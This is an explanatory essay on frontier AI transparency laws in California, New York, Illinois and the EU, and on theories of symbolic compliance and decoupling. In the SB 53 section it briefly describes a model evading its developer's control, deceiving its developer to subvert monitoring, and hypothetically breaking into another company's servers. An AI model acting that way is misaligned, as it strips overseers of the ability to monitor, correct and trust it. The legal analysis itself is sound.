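# Symbolic legislation and the gap between formal compliance and practice in frontier AI law

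## What frontier AI transparency laws require and what decoupling means

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report certain incidents to a public authority. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's and Illinois's start to apply a year later, and the European Union's AI Act has placed related duties on the same companies since August 2025. The three state laws require a developer to write a safety plan, publish it, follow it, and report what it finds, but they set no level of safety that a model must reach.

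Studies of other industries give some reason for caution about transparency laws. Firms in those industries have often responded to a legal duty by adopting a policy, setting up a compliance office or publishing an annual report, while making their main decisions much as before. Courts and regulators have sometimes accepted these measures as proof of compliance. Whether AI developers will respond the same way depends partly on what the laws require, and the requirements differ considerably even though the statutes are all called transparency laws.

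### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) supplied much of the text of the other two state laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year count as large frontier developers, and most of the act's obligations fall on them.

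The act covers only extreme risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

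Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which the industry usually calls a safety framework, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the use of outside testers, and the risks from models it runs internally. The act sets no standard for a good approach, and no official has to approve the framework before it is published.

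SB 53 is more than a disclosure law because its central section, now the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "comply with" its framework as well as write, implement and publish it. The legislative counsel's summary at the head of the bill omits "comply with", but under the penalty clause, a large developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law. The developer can still rewrite its framework whenever it likes. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification, but the act sets no standard for the justification.

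Several reporting duties accompany the framework. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only list the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card, the technical report that developers commonly publish alongside a new model, satisfies the requirement if it contains this information.

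California requires less public disclosure about models that stay inside the company. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The public has no right to see these summaries.

Any frontier developer must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass also qualifies. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring qualifies if the deception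 occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's servers and did modest damage would probably not qualify unless it had also deceived its developer in this way.

The act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with the framework. Both rules exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The act protects employees responsible for managing incident risk when they report a violation or a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

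Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones have duties under the act but no corresponding fine for violating them.

In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, was asking the state to toughen it. Ordinary California statutes from the 2026 session take effect on January 1, 2027, so the 2025 text of SB 53 governed developers' conduct in 2026 unless the legislature passed an urgency measure.

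### New York, Illinois and the European Union

An amendment weakened New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, before it reached its final form. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the definitive version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. It also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold.

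The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January follows California's act almost clause by clause but is stricter in a few places. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. They must report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the reports and can write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements.

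A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must identify the developer's ownership structure and business addresses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. This is the only provision in the New York text that bars a company from working on a model at all, and it concerns registering and paying a share of the office's costs, not the model's safety.

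Illinois went further on verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. California and New York law have no similar requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the act's provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework duty and the audits begin on January 1, 2028 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

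The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section, describe any material deviations, and assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for implementation have the authority to carry it out. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The Attorney General's copy has the same redactions.

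The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the model's provider to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model adequately secure. Providers must also keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. They can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its signatories also write a safety framework and commit to following it.

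| Law | Main duties on the largest developers | Dates | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; transparency reports; internal-use summaries; incident reports in 15 days | January 1, 2026 | No audit; Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, but incident reports in 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | January 1, 2027 | No audit; new state office with rulemaking power | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
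| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, but incident reports in 72 hours; disclosure statement every year | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models; assess and mitigate systemic risk; report serious incidents; secure the model | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

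### Disclosing, following a plan, meeting a standard

These laws mix three kinds of duty, and a developer can satisfy one while failing another. A duty to disclose requires the developer to publish or report information but does not restrict what it decides. A duty to follow its own plan holds the developer to whatever it chose to write. A duty to meet an external standard requires a level of care or safety set by someone else, regardless of what the plan contains.

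All four laws require disclosure, though in the EU more of the information goes to the regulator than to the public. The three state laws also require firms to follow their own frameworks. Legal scholars call this management-based regulation: firms write and follow their own risk plans, and the government prescribes neither the technology nor the result. Only the EU act sets a general external standard, since providers must mitigate systemic risk whether or not they have promised to in their own documents. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups portions of the EU act with the California and New York laws as regimes of disclosure and internal risk management. That describes the paperwork fairly but leaves out the mitigation duty. However, Article 55 gives no figure for how much mitigation is enough, and a provider that relies on the code of practice will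 spend much of its effort following a plan it wrote itself.

The Illinois audit adds no standard of its own. The auditor checks compliance with the section, so a developer that fully follows a weak framework should pass.

The California and New York legislatures were aware of the gap. In the findings that open SB 53, the California Legislature declared its intent to create more transparency and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no operative section of the act requires due care. New York's legislature had tried to impose such a duty in the bill it passed in June 2025, which barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with the transparency text.

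External standards can still apply to developers through general law, which SB 53 leaves in force. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 for public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The suit alleges that the company developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). These allegations concern the quality of the company's conduct, so a developer could face them even if it had filed every document on time.

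### Decoupling and the terms around it

The terms for compliance on paper come from the sociology of organizations and of law. A hypothetical example helps distinguish them. Suppose a developer's published framework requires two steps before any release. A separate team must spend ten working days trying to make the model carry out a cyberattack, and the head of security must then read the team's report.

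Researchers use the term "policy-practice decoupling" for a gap between an organization's formal rules and what its staff do. For example, a company might keep a rule on its website but give the team only two days to meet it before a launch, then release the model even though the rule hasn't been met.

Now suppose the team takes all ten days but tests the model without the browsing and coding tools that customers will have. The head of security reads every page of a thorough report that contains little information about what the released product could do. This is means-ends decoupling, in which everyone follows the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose. It is harder to spot because an inspector who compares the rule with the staff's diaries will find that they match.

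Either story can be a case of symbolic compliance, which means adopting policies, offices or reports that signal obedience to a law without changing the conduct the law addresses. Symbolic compliance doesn't require bad faith, and the staff who ran the useless test may have believed in it. A ceremonial rule can also begin to govern daily work later, a process known as recoupling. This would happen if a new head of security arrived two years later and refused to sign off on any launch before the tenth day.

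Legal endogeneity, in which regulated firms' own practice comes to define what counts as compliance, involves people outside the firm. Competitors copy the ten-day test, consultants recommend it, and auditors look for it. When an attorney general sues over a dangerous release, the judge notes that the developer ran its ten days, as the whole industry does, and concludes that it took reasonable care. The law absorbs a good standard if the test is good, but if it is the version without the tools, the court has approved a procedure that protects nobody and given other developers a legal reason to copy it.

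Symbolic legislation is law that expresses concern or settles a political conflict but that nobody designs or enforces to change conduct. Symbolic legislation by lawmakers and symbolic compliance by firms can occur separately. Firms may respond to a serious statute with empty paperwork, and a statute its sponsors saw as a gesture may still worry a company's lawyers enough that the company changes a launch.

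The state laws make policy-practice decoupling unlawful for large developers, because shipping after two days would breach the developer's own framework. They do little about means-ends decoupling. The developer in the second story followed its framework, so it breaks the law only if it makes a misleading claim about what the test showed. The EU's mitigation duty could cover that case, but officials would first have to decide what counts as adequate testing.

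### When a duty has changed practice

A duty has changed practice if a developer makes a different development decision than it would have made without the duty. Development decisions are choices about a model's training, testing, internal use, security or release, including choices to delay or cancel. A longer report is not itself a change in practice, but it can lead to one, for instance if an employee or investor reads it and objects, and the developer then holds the model back.

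In the invented case, a developer passes the test if it postpones a launch by a week to finish its ten days because its lawyers warn of a penalty, even if the team finds nothing. A developer that would have run the same ten days anyway does not pass, so a company can comply fully without the law having had any effect. This is a real possibility under SB 53. The California Legislature found that the major developers had already adopted and published frameworks voluntarily, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is weak evidence that the law changed anything.

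The law may also change a company's decision without changing anything an outsider can see. When a rival releases a stronger model, for example, a company might keep an expensive commitment that it would have dropped if breaking it were still lawful.

Nobody can observe how the same developer would have acted without the legal duty, so the evidence has to be indirect. Researchers can compare the developer's conduct before and after the law, compare companies on either side of the revenue threshold, or look for an internal memo that cites the statute as the reason for a delay. All of this evidence can mislead. For example, a developer that stops a training run after an accident may be responding to the accident or to its customers, and the pause is an effect of the law only if the company would have continued the run without the duty.

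The test also doesn't show whether a change was an improvement. Once published promises become enforceable, a cautious lawyer may advise the developer to delete the strictest ones. If the developer deletes them and then tests its next model for two days instead of the ten it would otherwise have spent, the duty has changed practice for the worse.

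## Theories of why firms adopt rules without following them

### Laws written to reassure

Sometimes firms carry on as before because the legislature never designed the law to stop them. The political scientist Murray Edelman gave the best-known account of such laws in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). He was puzzled by regulatory statutes that Congress had passed amid great publicity. The regulated industries often kept most of their advantages, yet the public that had wanted the statutes rarely complained.

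Murray Edelman explained symbolic legislation by the difference between an organized industry and an unorganized public. A large, scattered public that feels threatened by economic forces it can't follow wants reassurance that somebody has dealt with the threat, and the passing of a law provides it. Firms in the regulated industry want licenses, exemptions and favorable rulings, so the law's passage settles very little for them. Their lawyers continue to meet the agency every week after the public has turned to other matters. Edelman called the public's inactivity "quiescence" and thought it helped organized groups, since few people were left to object when the agency gave way.

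A law can remain symbolic only where people can't easily see its results. Commuters know whether the fare went up, but few voters can tell whether an antitrust office has made markets more competitive. This theory doesn't explain cases well where a law's supporters stay organized after it passes and keep winning concrete gains from the agency.

The Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert studied Norway's Housemaid Law of 1948, which regulated the working hours and overtime of domestic servants. He and his colleagues interviewed housewives and maids in Oslo a couple of years later and found that many knew little about the law and many households broke it. Its language was hard for the people it concerned to understand, and enforcement depended on a maid complaining about the family she lived with. In parliament, some speakers had praised the bill as an important reform, while others supported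 it because it would change little. Aubert read the result as a compromise in which the reformers got their statute and their opponents got weak enforcement, an outcome that did not require anyone to plan a sham.

A law can also fail because legislators misjudged the problem or ran out of money, so low compliance alone doesn't prove that it was symbolic. Better evidence would be that legislators knew about an effective sanction and removed it during drafting. New York's cut to the RAISE Act's penalties looks like such evidence, though legislators may also cut a penalty simply to match California's.

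In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec considered a symbolic reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal. One of the act's rules made companies disclose whether they had an ethics code for senior financial officers. If legislators thought share prices had fallen only because investors had lost confidence, such a rule was an easy way to restore it without disturbing business. Krawiec added that this would work only if investors were rather naive. She also argued that legislators have a reason to leave contested laws vague, because a court or an agency then has to make the choices that could lose legislators votes.

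Some legal scholars use the term more favorably. Schwitters (2016) describes a more idealistic program of "communicative or symbolic legislation", in which a law expresses a value and invites people to work out what it requires. The legal sociologist John Griffiths objected to asking whether a law has worked from the legislature's point of view. He proposed starting on the "shop floor", with the rules people follow there and the groups that uphold them. A researcher who did this in Oslo might have found a maid citing the Housemaid Law to get her evening off, without going to court.

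### Why organizations avoid inspecting themselves

Aubert's explanation concerns the legislature, but organizations also adopt rules they don't follow when nobody has weakened the law, and sometimes when there is no law. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan asked why so many organizations have formal departments and procedures with little connection to their daily work.

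Meyer and Rowan begin with shared beliefs about what a proper organization looks like. People expect a hospital to have a quality committee and a large company to have an ethics officer. Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths because people take the value of such structures for granted, without checking whether the committee improves anybody's health. According to *Institutionalized Organizations*, an organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, resources and stability, and becomes more likely to survive. A lender or government department can find out whether a company has an ethics officer much more easily than it can find out what she achieves.

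A firm's adopted structure may fit its work badly, so that following every procedure would slow production. Abolishing the procedures would mean losing the approval that came with them, so managers keep them but let employees depart from them in practice. This is called policy-practice decoupling.

Inspection threatens this arrangement. Suppose a bank requires its branch managers to certify every quarter that they have reviewed their loan files. Head office can then truthfully report that every branch has certified. If it sent someone to look, it might learn that half the files had not been read, and it would then have to discipline its managers or knowingly tolerate the breach. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations in this position replace inspection and evaluation with "a logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that colleagues are doing their jobs. Senior managers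 can report compliance without lying because they have deliberately avoided learning about breaches.

Meyer and Rowan's theory applies best where outsiders can't judge an organization's output and its survival depends on their approval. A factory that ships bad bolts soon loses customers whatever its quality manual contains, so its managers have good reason to inspect the bolts. A frontier developer's customers likewise learn from daily use how fast and accurate its models are, but they can't tell whether a model that has caused no catastrophe is safe or the developer has been lucky. The theory therefore implies that developers will check performance more closely than catastrophic risk. A developer that checked both equally closely, without an outside demand to do so, would be evidence against it.

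The theory is less good at explaining why one firm decouples and another doesn't. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some responses were deliberate, while others emerged from local decisions that nobody had coordinated across the firm. The distinction matters to regulators because a fine may deter a manager who is faking compliance but does little when a company's offices have failed to coordinate.

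### What changes when outsiders start checking

An obvious remedy is to check whether organizations follow their policies. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued that growing demands for accountability and transparency were already increasing the pressure on organizations to bring their practices into line with their policies. They thought that means-ends decoupling, in which organizations follow policies that have little clear connection to their intended outcomes, was becoming more common as a result.

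Firms move from policy-practice decoupling, where they ignore their own policies, to means-ends decoupling, where they follow policies that may not achieve their purpose, because outsiders can check compliance more easily than results. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that 400 employees attended a safety course. To learn whether the course prevented any accidents, she would need years of data and a comparison group. She therefore counts attendance, and a company that used to ignore its training policy hires trainers and keeps registers. The company now follows its policy, but if the course is useless, accidents continue at the same rate.

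This second condition can waste more resources than the first, because employees spend working hours following a useless policy instead of ignoring it. Bromley and Powell expected organizations in this state to grow more complicated internally, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their main goals. But a firm that carries out a procedure may notice that it doesn't work and improve it, which a firm that ignores its policy will not do.

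The danger is greatest where practices are hard to observe and nobody can connect them reliably to results. Frank Wijen's research on sustainability standards suggests that closing the gap between rules and practice can then widen the gap between practice and results. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) is a response to his paper. Firm, uniform rules with strong incentives get people to comply, but they fit badly where the right action differs from place to place. If a coffee standard required ten shade trees per hectare, for example, inspectors could count the trees, so farmers would plant them, including a farmer whose real problem is fertilizer running into the river. The standard-setter could let each farm choose its own remedy, but then inspectors would have trouble telling a sensible remedy from an excuse. The state AI laws take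 this flexible approach.

Bromley and Powell's claim would be wrong if closer monitoring usually improved outcomes as well as paperwork, or if closely monitored firms kept ignoring their policies. The first possibility is hard to test because researchers need a good measure of outcomes to show that a rule doesn't work even when firms follow it. Where one exists, auditors could use it too, and the gap between compliance and outcomes should close. The theory is therefore hardest to test in fields where outcomes are hard to measure, which is also where it is most plausible.

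### From company practice to legal standard

These accounts treat the law as fixed and organizations as adapting to it. In *Working Law* (2016), Lauren Edelman argued that the law changes too. Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and why discrimination persisted when nearly every company had a policy against it. Her theory, legal endogeneity, has six stages. The history of internal grievance procedures, which Krawiec retells, illustrates most of them.

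1. **Ambiguous law.** Title VII of the act forbids discrimination in employment. It doesn't define discrimination, and it doesn't tell employers how to prove that they haven't discriminated.
2. **Professional framing.** Few executives read statutes, so lawyers, consultants and personnel managers tell them what the law demands. From the 1960s to the 1980s, personnel and legal journals recommended internal grievance procedures and promised that courts would give employers credit for them. The promise had little legal basis, since courts decided most discrimination claims under a rule that made employers automatically liable.
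3. **Diffusion.** The employers most exposed to legal scrutiny, such as federal contractors and universities, adopted the procedures first. Others copied them, and before long an employer without one looked careless.
4. **Managerialization.** The staff who run a procedure tend to translate legal complaints into management problems. A charge of racial bias may become a personality clash, which they settle with a transfer or a training session. No one decides whether the company broke the law.
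5. **Mobilization.** An employee who sees a fair-looking procedure may conclude that she has no case, or may fear retaliation and never use it. If she does sue, the lawyers on both sides argue about the procedure.
6. **Deference.** Judges begin to infer fair treatment from the existence of a procedure without examining whether it works. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the Supreme Court found the bank's procedure inadequate, because the victim apparently had to complain first to the man she accused, but suggested that a better one might help an employer's defense. In 1998, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton*, it established a defense based partly on such procedures. Advisers could now cite the Supreme Court for what they had been claiming all along.

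Lauren Edelman called the law endogenous because the last step feeds back into the second. She and her colleagues tested parts of the sequence using employer surveys and court opinions.

Three findings would count against the theory. The first is that employers adopt a structure only after courts have begun to reward it, which would mean they are following the law rather than making it. The second is that judges regularly check whether an employer's procedures work and rule against the employer if they don't. The third is that the structures reduce discrimination, in which case deferring to them would do no harm. Reviewers of *Working Law* took up the third point in a 2019 symposium. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, and *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) contends that managerialization doesn't always damage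 workplace equality, though it typically does in a market economy whose courts defer to employers.

These objections are hard to settle because researchers can't observe discrimination directly. As Krawiec points out, they observe complaints, and a good grievance office may increase complaints by making employees more willing to speak up. So researchers can show that judges defer to grievance procedures without knowing whether the judges are wrong to do so.

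Krawiec later applied the theory to banking in *Let's Talk* (2019), which draws three enabling conditions from *Working Law*: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and the presence of legal intermediaries. Ambiguity leaves room for a company's own version of compliance. Without an outcome measure, nobody can show that this version is failing, and the intermediaries spread it among firms and eventually into court. A limit on smokestack emissions, measured by a sensor in the stack, is clear and has a measurable outcome, so a consultant would struggle to persuade a judge that setting up an emissions committee was equivalent to meeting the limit. Frontier AI law has at least the second condition, since there is no agreed measure of how much a safety framework reduces catastrophic risk.

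### Cosmetic compliance

In Lauren Edelman's account, managers and judges mostly act in good faith and come to see familiar procedures as fair. Krawiec's earlier article explains a similar result by self-interest. She compared a law to an incomplete contract. The parties to a contract can't foresee everything, and a court can't verify some of the things they care about, such as how hard somebody tried. They have to settle the gaps later, and the party with the most at stake and the best information tends to do so to its own advantage. With a new law, she argued, the regulated companies and their professional advisers are in that position. The people the law should protect are usually absent when the gaps are settled.

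Advisers have reasons to exaggerate legal risk. Frightened clients buy more advice and rarely discover that the caution was unnecessary, whereas a lawsuit can expose a lawyer who understated the risk. Advisers needn't be cynical about this, since people easily persuade themselves that what benefits them also benefits their clients. They also favor remedies they can supply, such as manuals and training courses, which companies accept because they are cheaper than changing a profitable practice.

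Krawiec drew mainly on employment discrimination law, including the grievance procedures described above, but also traced the history of the federal guidelines for sentencing organizations. In the mid-1980s, after a scandal over fraud and kickbacks, 55 defense contractors agreed to adopt ethics codes and appoint ethics officers, largely to fend off regulators. The commission that wrote the sentencing guidelines heard testimony from the contractors' group. Early drafts gave companies no credit for compliance programs. One proposal would have tied fines to the social harm and the probability of detection, but the commission dropped it as unworkable. The final guidelines of 1991, for which business groups had lobbied hard, let a convicted company with an "effective" program cut its fine by up to 60 percent. SB 53 similarly grew out of the AI companies' voluntary frameworks.

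Krawiec thought that reducing penalties for companies with good compliance programs would have two bad effects. Companies that profited from misconduct could imitate a good program and escape part of the penalty, because courts find it hard to judge effectiveness after the fact. Companies that already obeyed the law for other reasons would also have to buy the standard program, since they would look guilty without one when something went wrong. In 2003 she found little evidence that compliance programs reduced violations.

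Only two organizations obtained the sentencing reduction for an effective program between 1994 and 2001. Even so, 53 percent of ethics officers surveyed in 2000 said the guidelines had strongly influenced their organization's commitment to ethics. Companies seem to have been responding to what they, or their advisers, believed a program might be worth.

Krawiec accepted that most managers sincerely want to prevent violations. She also acknowledged that other kinds of self-regulation might work better, and that judges may approve weak compliance programs because they dislike the lawsuits. The incentive she described, to adopt programs that only look effective, would be much weaker if a regulator could identify working programs at reasonable cost and rewarded only those.

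### When paper compliance pays

Krawiec gives two reasons why a firm might choose an ineffective compliance program. The firm may profit from breaking the law because penalties are too low or some violations go undetected. Alternatively, managers may collect the gains from misconduct while others bear the losses.

Let D be what a firm saves by publishing a rule and not following it. Let q be the chance that outsiders find out, F the fine, and R everything else the firm then loses, such as customers, staff and damages in court. For a firm that cares only about expected profit, paper compliance pays when

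D > q(F + R).

For example, a developer might save $50 million by skipping the tests in its own framework and launching early. If it has an even chance of being found out (q = 0.5), its expected loss equals the saving when F + R is $100 million. California's maximum fine for one violation, F, is $1 million, so the other losses, R, must reach $99 million to deter the developer.

Doubling the fine lowers the required R by only $1 million. Raising the chance of exposure from 50 to 60 percent lowers it by almost $17 million, because it also makes reputational and legal losses more likely. At a 10 percent chance, R must be $499 million. With a fine this small, a transparency law deters mainly by helping other people discover violations, which works only if they then do something that costs the developer money.

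In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stated a revenue run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) of $47 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover is about 11 days of revenue, or $1.4 billion if the run rate stands in for turnover. Even a chance of about 3.5 percent of paying that fine would be enough to cancel the $50 million saving, without counting any other consequences.

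The comparison is rough. The EU calculates its fine from the preceding financial year's turnover, which is lower than a fast-growing company's current run rate. If last year's turnover was a quarter of the current run rate, the maximum fine would be less than three days of current revenue. Both figures are maximums, and regulators often impose less. But California's cap applies to each violation, so a developer that broke its framework many times could owe more than $1 million.

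Nobody has measured D or q for a frontier developer, and the values here are invented. The formula uses one probability for the fine and for the other losses, although a company can lose customers over a leaked memo without being prosecuted. It also treats R as separate from the law, but a legal duty may raise R, because customers and judges may take a broken law more seriously than a broken promise. D should be a net figure, because tests sometimes prevent an expensive accident. A developer that expects them to do so may run them even without the threat of a fine.

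The largest simplification is treating the firm as a single actor that calculates its gains and losses. Krawiec's second reason applies here, since an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date may gain from skipping the tests even when the company loses. A general counsel who fears a public lawsuit may insist on the tests even when the company could expect to gain by skipping them. In Meyer and Rowan's account, nobody makes this calculation, because nobody has checked whether the tests took place.

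### Two theories from 2026

Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas to AI. Nobody has yet tested either one.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, add a customer to the economic calculation. In their model, a vendor sells an AI system to an organization such as a hospital. The vendor chooses how easy the system is for outsiders to check (auditability) and how much work to put into reducing harm (mitigation). The hospital buys only if auditability meets a fixed minimum, such as a required certificate, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is worthwhile only if the hospital can use evidence of harm, for example to get compensation or to make a credible threat to leave. When switching vendors is expensive, that threat is weak, so the hospital monitors less. The regulator can penalize the vendor only if someone produces evidence.

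The vendor anticipates all this. It raises auditability exactly to the floor and stops, because any more would cost money and make a penalty likelier. Its mitigation then depends on the penalty it expects:

mitigation = (penalty scale ÷ cost of mitigation) × (H + Δ).

Here H is the exposure to penalties that comes from the vendor's own auditability and the customer's monitoring, and Δ is the exposure added by independent auditors whom the vendor can't control. "Proxy compliance" means that the vendor meets the visible floor but mitigates less than would be best for society. In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm without mitigation is 0.6.

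| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit (Δ) | Mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked-in customer, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

The vendor holds the same certificate in all three rows. Easier switching reduces the harm somewhat, but with these numbers an independent audit exposure of about 0.42 would eliminate it at any switching cost. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit done for show adds almost nothing to Δ. Incident reporting also adds almost nothing if its scope is narrow or follow-up is weak, and California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow.

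The model's numbers are illustrative and aren't calibrated to any market. The model has one vendor, one round and a risk whose size everyone knows, whereas the size of catastrophic risk from AI is disputed. Customers may also play a smaller role in frontier AI, because a customer in the model monitors more when it would suffer more of the harm, and a cyberattack or an engineered disease would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. Evidence against the theory would include vendors with locked-in customers mitigating as much as vendors whose customers can leave easily, or independent access making no difference to mitigation.

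*The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (Frimpong, 2026) proposes that adding committees or policies in response to regulation can leave an organization with less control over its AI systems than it had before. This goes further than ordinary decoupling, in which a new committee or policy has no effect on the work.

He describes four ways this could happen. Authority fragments as legal, risk, ethics and security departments each gain a share of the decision. Some of the new bodies are symbolic, such as an advisory committee without a veto. Control moves to vendors when the organization relies on them for its models and even its compliance tools. Intervention slows because staff who see a problem need several approvals before they can switch anything off. A bank might respond to a new AI rule by creating three review bodies, then find during a malfunction that none of them is sure it has the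 authority to suspend the lending model.

The hypothesis concerns organizations that use AI, especially banks, hospitals, insurers and public agencies. Loss of control to vendors applies much less to a company that trains its own models, but fragmented authority and slow approvals could still affect a frontier developer. A framework that gave one named person the power to stop a launch would guard against both problems. Frimpong recommends concentrated veto authority and doesn't oppose regulation.

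His paper is conceptual and contains no data. Comparing heavily and lightly regulated organizations wouldn't settle the matter, because regulators tend to impose more rules where systems are already complex and hard to control. A more informative test would measure how long the same organization takes to shut down a faulty system before and after a new rule takes effect. If shutdowns became faster as the organization added committees, the hypothesis would be wrong for that organization.

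## Employer surveys and court decisions

American civil rights statutes forbid employers to discriminate, but none requires private employers to open an equal-opportunity office or set up a grievance procedure. Employers widely adopted both anyway. Lauren Edelman's attempts to explain why led to her theory of legal endogeneity, in which firms' own practices come to define compliance.

### The spread of equal-opportunity offices

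In her 1990 article *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, Lauren Edelman asked why a growing number of employers gave their nonunion staff due-process protections, such as a formal way to contest a dismissal. Neither government mandates nor union demands could explain the trend. She argued that employers were responding to a broader "legal environment", in which civil rights law had changed what people expected of a fair employer even where no rule applied directly.

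Two years later she published the survey that other researchers cite most, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*. It covered 346 organizations across the United States and recorded when each had created an equal-opportunity office or written antidiscrimination rules. Organizations with close ties to government tended to do so first, and others followed. The Civil Rights Act's ambiguity also left organizations to measure their own compliance, according to *Organizations and Law*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on her work.

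The order of adoption fits the idea that employers wanted to look lawful to whoever was watching them. It also fits a less cynical account, since an employer that officials watch closely has more reason to change its hiring as well as its paperwork. The survey can't separate the two explanations because it recorded what employers set up, not what then happened to their workers. According to the abstract of a later research grant to Lauren Edelman, available on Grantome, previous research offered few clues to how these structures shaped life inside an organization or whether they led employees to assert their rights. A count of AI developers with published safety frameworks has the same limitation.

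### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

James Westphal and Edward Zajac, who study corporate governance, could observe decoupling directly because large American companies disclose what their boards have approved, and later filings show what the companies did.

Their *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over about two decades. Shareholders generally wanted long-term incentive plans, which tie part of a chief executive's pay to the company's results over several years. Many companies adopted one and then made little or no use of it. This was more common where the chief executive had a lot of power over the board and where the company had been performing badly.

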